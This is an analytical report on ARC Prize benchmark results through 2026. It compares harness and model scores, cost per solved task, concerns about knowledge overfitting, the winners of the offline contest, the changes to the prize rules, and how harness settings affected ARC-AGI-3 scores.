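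The method also worked with models other than Gemini. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes versions built on models from OpenAI and xAI. ARC Prize considers the harnesses of 2025 domain-specific. Poetiq responded that its ARC solver is specialized but the larger system behind it is general, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The ARC results cannot show whether the larger system is general, because every ARC task includes demonstration pairs that can be used to check an answer, and many real problems have no equivalent.

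Commercial models also do some refining themselves. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. ARC Prize quotes passages in which models find a flaw in their solution and examine alternatives. It expects providers to build more of this checking into their systems, which would reduce the need for a separate harness.

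Deep Think scored 45% on the semi-private set at $77.16 per task, according to TechTalks. Poetiq's harness scored nine points higher at less than half the cost. ARC Prize named Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, so it evidently did not count Deep Think's result as final.

### What a solved task cost

Dividing the cost per task by the share of tasks solved gives the cost of each success, including the money spent on failures.

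| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Evaluation set | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.0% | Private | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Semi-private | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Pang, with Grok-4 | 26.0% | Semi-private | $3.97 | $15.27 |
| Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Semi-private | $31 | $57 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | Semi-private | $77.16 | $171 |

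Poetiq's average cost understates the cost of each additional task it solves, because Gemini 3 Pro could already solve many of the tasks cheaply. On 120 tasks, Gemini alone would cost about $97 and solve 37. With Poetiq's harness, it would cost about $3,720 and solve 65, or about $131 for each extra solved task. Switching from Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 4.5 costs only about $21 per extra solved task, but raises the score only to 37.6%.

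These prices fell quickly. According to The Decoder, Poetiq had reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by December 25, 2025, for less than $8 per task. That score is for the public evaluation set, whose answers are published, so it is not directly comparable with the verified 54%. In February 2026, Imbue (2026) used a similar evolutionary search to raise the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1% on the public set, at $8.71 per task.

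NVARC's cost is less certain than the table suggests. The $0.20 figure is based on dividing a contest entry's $50 of computing among 240 tasks, but the notes on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* divide it among 120. By that count, NVARC would cost about $0.42 per task and $1.73 per solved task, still less than Gemini 3 Pro. Neither estimate includes the cost of generating puzzles and training the model before the contest. Commercial prices are what a customer pays, and may include a profit margin and some of the provider's development costs.

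The scores also come from different tasks, since NVARC's 24% is for the private set and the commercial scores are for the semi-private set. NVARC's best score on the semi-private set was 27.64%, only about four tasks behind Gemini 3 Pro, though NVARC's system solves only ARC-style puzzles.

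## What the organizers concluded in December 2025 and how it held up in 2026

ARC Prize published its conclusions with the list of winners in December 2025 and restated them in its technical report a month later. The conclusions covered how far AI reasoning depends on knowledge, whether ARC scores had become inflated, what still kept entrants from winning the Grand Prize, and what the next benchmark would require.

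### Reasoning and knowledge

ARC Prize concluded that AI could reliably automate any kind of task that meets two conditions, with "no new science needed". The underlying model's training data must cover the domain well, and there must be a way to check the results. Competitive programming meets both, since examples of code are plentiful and programs can be checked by running tests. As evidence, the organizers pointed to 2025 results on ARC-AGI-2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad and in the ICPC, a university programming contest.

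The organizers also thought that AI systems reason well only in areas their training covers, while people can reason about things they know little about. They expected a steady run of results over the next 12 to 24 months, as people worked out which problems justified the cost of gathering knowledge and building checkers. They wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction.

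The conclusion about automation held up well. By the time ARC Prize released its 2026 results, Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, and OpenAI had a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organizers cited both as signs that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. Mathematics fits the two conditions because it has a huge literature and proofs that can be checked. The organizers now plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

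The claim that reasoning is tied to knowledge is harder to test, because ARC Prize offered no measure of knowledge coverage independent of success. If a model does well in an unfamiliar domain, one can always conclude that its training covered the domain after all. The games of ARC-AGI-3 come closest to a fair test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games leave out the cultural knowledge models usually rely on. The best models now play them almost perfectly under favourable conditions. That counts against a strict version of the claim, unless the providers trained their models on similar games, which outsiders cannot check.

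### Knowledge overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, so a hidden test set reveals the problem. Hidden tests are less useful against what ARC Prize calls knowledge overfitting, because a model trained on a lot of public material will do well on both the public tasks and hidden tasks that closely resemble them. ARC Prize believed this was happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it could not tell whether providers were doing it on purpose.

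Its evidence was a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. ARC Prize had given the model grids as plain lists of integers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the correct ARC colours for 3 and 6. Someone guessing two different colours from the ten at random would get both right one time in 90, and would have no obvious reason to think of colours.

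The passage is strong evidence that Deep Think's training data included ARC material. This is unsurprising because the public tasks have been online since 2019 and the training set exists to teach the format. The passage does not show that the model had seen any hidden task, or that recognizing the format helped it find the right rule. ARC Prize believes familiarity raises scores but acknowledges it cannot say by how much.

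One way to find out would be to replace the ten digits with arbitrary symbols and run the same tasks again. The rules would be unchanged, and a person looking at coloured grids would see no difference. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model relies on the familiar form, although unfamiliar symbols could also make the grids harder for it to read. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also changes how a model receives its grids, but it uses the games of ARC-AGI-3 and studies whether perception or planning limits the score. Even a good test with new symbols would miss part of the effect, because a model could still have learned which kinds of rules ARC's designers like to use.

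Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch only on puzzles, scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard. NVARC's best live score in 2025 was 27.64%, with a language model about 50 times as large. A system can therefore solve about a third of the hidden tasks without first learning from general text.

This result fits the organizers' suspicion, since it suggests that practice on ARC-like puzzles transfers to the hidden ones. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, even lists among the benchmark's attractions that the training tasks contain every concept needed for the evaluation tasks. He trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card, and it solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 7% of ARC-AGI-2's. But the organizers chose the training tasks to introduce all the basic concepts, so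 some overlap is intended. Much of what the benchmark is supposed to measure is the ability to learn a concept from one puzzle and apply it in another. The 76-million-parameter model's result shows that part of the test doesn't require broad knowledge, but not how much familiarity adds to a commercial model's score.

In *Results*, ARC Prize's list of model scores, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.44% and 2.55% respectively. The gap doesn't prove overfitting, because ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration and memory, and the two models may have run under different settings. But it does mean that a score above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is a poor predictor of how well a model will learn an unfamiliar game.

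### Commercial scores pass 85%

In December 2025 the organizers judged that closing the remaining accuracy gap would mainly take engineering, while closing the efficiency gap still required "science and ideas". The highest verified score at the time was 54%, achieved by Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI matched it within the month without an outside harness. Its GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, according to figures collected by IntuitionLabs, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1. An updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think came close to 85% early in 2026. From June onwards, ARC Prize's list shows the leading models well above the threshold:

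| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2, 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

A score of 95.8% on a set of 120 tasks means about five were unsolved. Cheaper models also improved. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 89.2% in September, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 78.1%. All these models score well above the average person, who solves between half and two-thirds of the tasks.

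Progress was uneven. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in October but only 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%. Every developer has access to the public ARC files, so access alone is not enough for a high score.

### The contest results of December 4, 2026

Commercial models cannot enter the contest, so it was still unclear whether anyone could reach 85% offline and on cheap hardware. Faisal reports that four teams did. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% on the private evaluation set, and Tufa Labs came second. A second news report, EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), gives the same winning score. NVARC had won a year earlier with 24%.

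These scores are better protected against leaks than the commercial ones, because the private tasks have never passed through a provider's servers. They could still reflect knowledge overfitting, since the private tasks were designed to match the other evaluation sets.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one of the leading systems works. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four L4 processors for twelve hours, the same compute limits as in 2025. If its score dropped from public to private by as much as the 2025 prize-winners' scores did, its private score would be 85% or lower, so the public score alone does not show that it is among the four.

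The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model work as coding agents, each in its own workspace. An agent writes a program that might express the puzzle's rule, runs it, and changes it if the output is wrong. Another step, which Frieder calls the refiner, inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate grids.

Such a model had to be heavily compressed to fit on the contest machine. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes, while the machine's four L4 GPUs have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Most of a model of this kind consists of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few are active at a time. Frieder removed some experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter, a precision at which even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes. Such heavy rounding damages a model,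 so he trained the compressed version to imitate the original.

Speed was the other constraint, because the limits still allowed only 12 GPU-minutes per task. An agent that stops to run a program would normally have to reprocess its whole history before continuing. Frieder modified the software that runs the model to keep each agent's state between steps and to move part of the history into the computer's ordinary memory. He also trained a small model on records of the agents' work to predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checked all at once. One selected entry used weights he had improved further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

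### Better engineering or a better model

Frieder favours the engineering explanation. He attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component, hence "no silver bullets". In 2025, researchers already knew how to prune and distil models, round their weights, and guess tokens ahead. On this reading, ARC Prize was right that the contest teams needed a year of careful work rather than a new theory of reasoning.

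But compressing a model can at best preserve its abilities, and this model was far stronger than any the 2025 teams used. Barbadillo's 2025 attempt to have a model write and test programs failed on every private task, and he blamed his starting model. Frieder's agents also write and test programs, but they use a model 44 times the size of NVARC's 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and they solve most of the tasks. A smaller related model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scored 42.4% on ARC Prize's list in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, the top verified commercial model when ARC Prize announced the 2025 winners, scored 37.6%.

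The better model probably explains more of the rise, while engineering made it possible to run that model within the limits. Running Frieder's software with an open model from 2025 would test this directly. If the score stayed near 24%, the better model would account for most of the rise. Neither that result nor a higher score would fully confirm the organizers' conclusion, because it is unclear whether their use of "engineering" includes Alibaba's work to produce a stronger model.

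Their statement about efficiency held up less well, at least if efficiency means the cost of solving a task. Accuracy rose from 24% to 91% in a year, with limits unchanged at about 21 cents per task. If efficiency instead means how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill, as in Chollet's original definition, the result shows little, because the price per task excludes the enormous cost of training the underlying model.

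Cheaper methods with new ideas exist, but their accuracy is much lower. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic concepts. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%) at $0.000035 per task, more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, about four points above NVARC's best live score in 2025. The gain could partly be luck, since repeated runs of such systems differ by a couple of points.

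### The prize money

ARC Prize changed the 2026 rules during the contest. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* originally offered $425,000 for the top score and a $200,000 bonus for the first eligible team to reach 85%. The revised version cut the bonus to $150,000, which explains the figure in Faisal's report. It also set aside $275,000 for the eight highest scores, including $75,000 for first place, and turned the Grand Prize into a $275,000 award for the best written account of a solution. The total for the ARC-AGI-2 contest remained $700,000.

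Faisal reports that the four teams above 85% shared the bonus, although both versions of the rules reserved it for the first eligible solution. He puts Chen's total winnings from the score and paper prizes at roughly $450,000. First place, the Grand Prize and a quarter of the bonus would come to $387,500, so the total is plausible if Chen also won a substantial paper prize. EconoTimes also names Chen as the Grand Prize winner. The revised rules awarded that prize for the written account, so winning it in 2026 was not quite the same achievement as it would have been in 2025.

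### ARC-AGI-3 and the need for new ideas

The organizers expected their next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, to require new ideas. It launched in March 2026 and consists of turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player must discover both the rules and the goal by trying out actions. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than a human baseline.

Progress was slow at first. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in early July, the latter achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month.

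Part of the difficulty came from the test's software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

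Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind, provided they are available to all users and are reported along with the cost. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged that differences in settings between providers create "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now reports two setups. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other setup, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

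| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the others. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2%. It scores 97.72% on ARC Prize's general list, so that score must come from a more favourable setup. The adapter also cut the cost of a full GPT-6 Astra run from about $26,000 to about $19,000, because a model that retains what it has learned needs less work to finish a game.

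Outside developers got similar gains by changing the software around a model. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. They scored 99% on the public games, although they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* lists AVO's result under the public games, with no time limit. The public games seem easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the official harness.

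The prediction that ARC-AGI-3 would need new ideas looks doubtful for commercial models. They went from below 1% to 100% in eight months, and the settings that made the most visible difference were ones OpenAI already used in its products. The models themselves also improved, with the best score under the standard harness rising from 0.51% to 81.2%, and the providers may have used new, unpublished training methods. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

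In the offline contest, the benchmark remains unbeaten. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 prize for a score of 100% went unclaimed.
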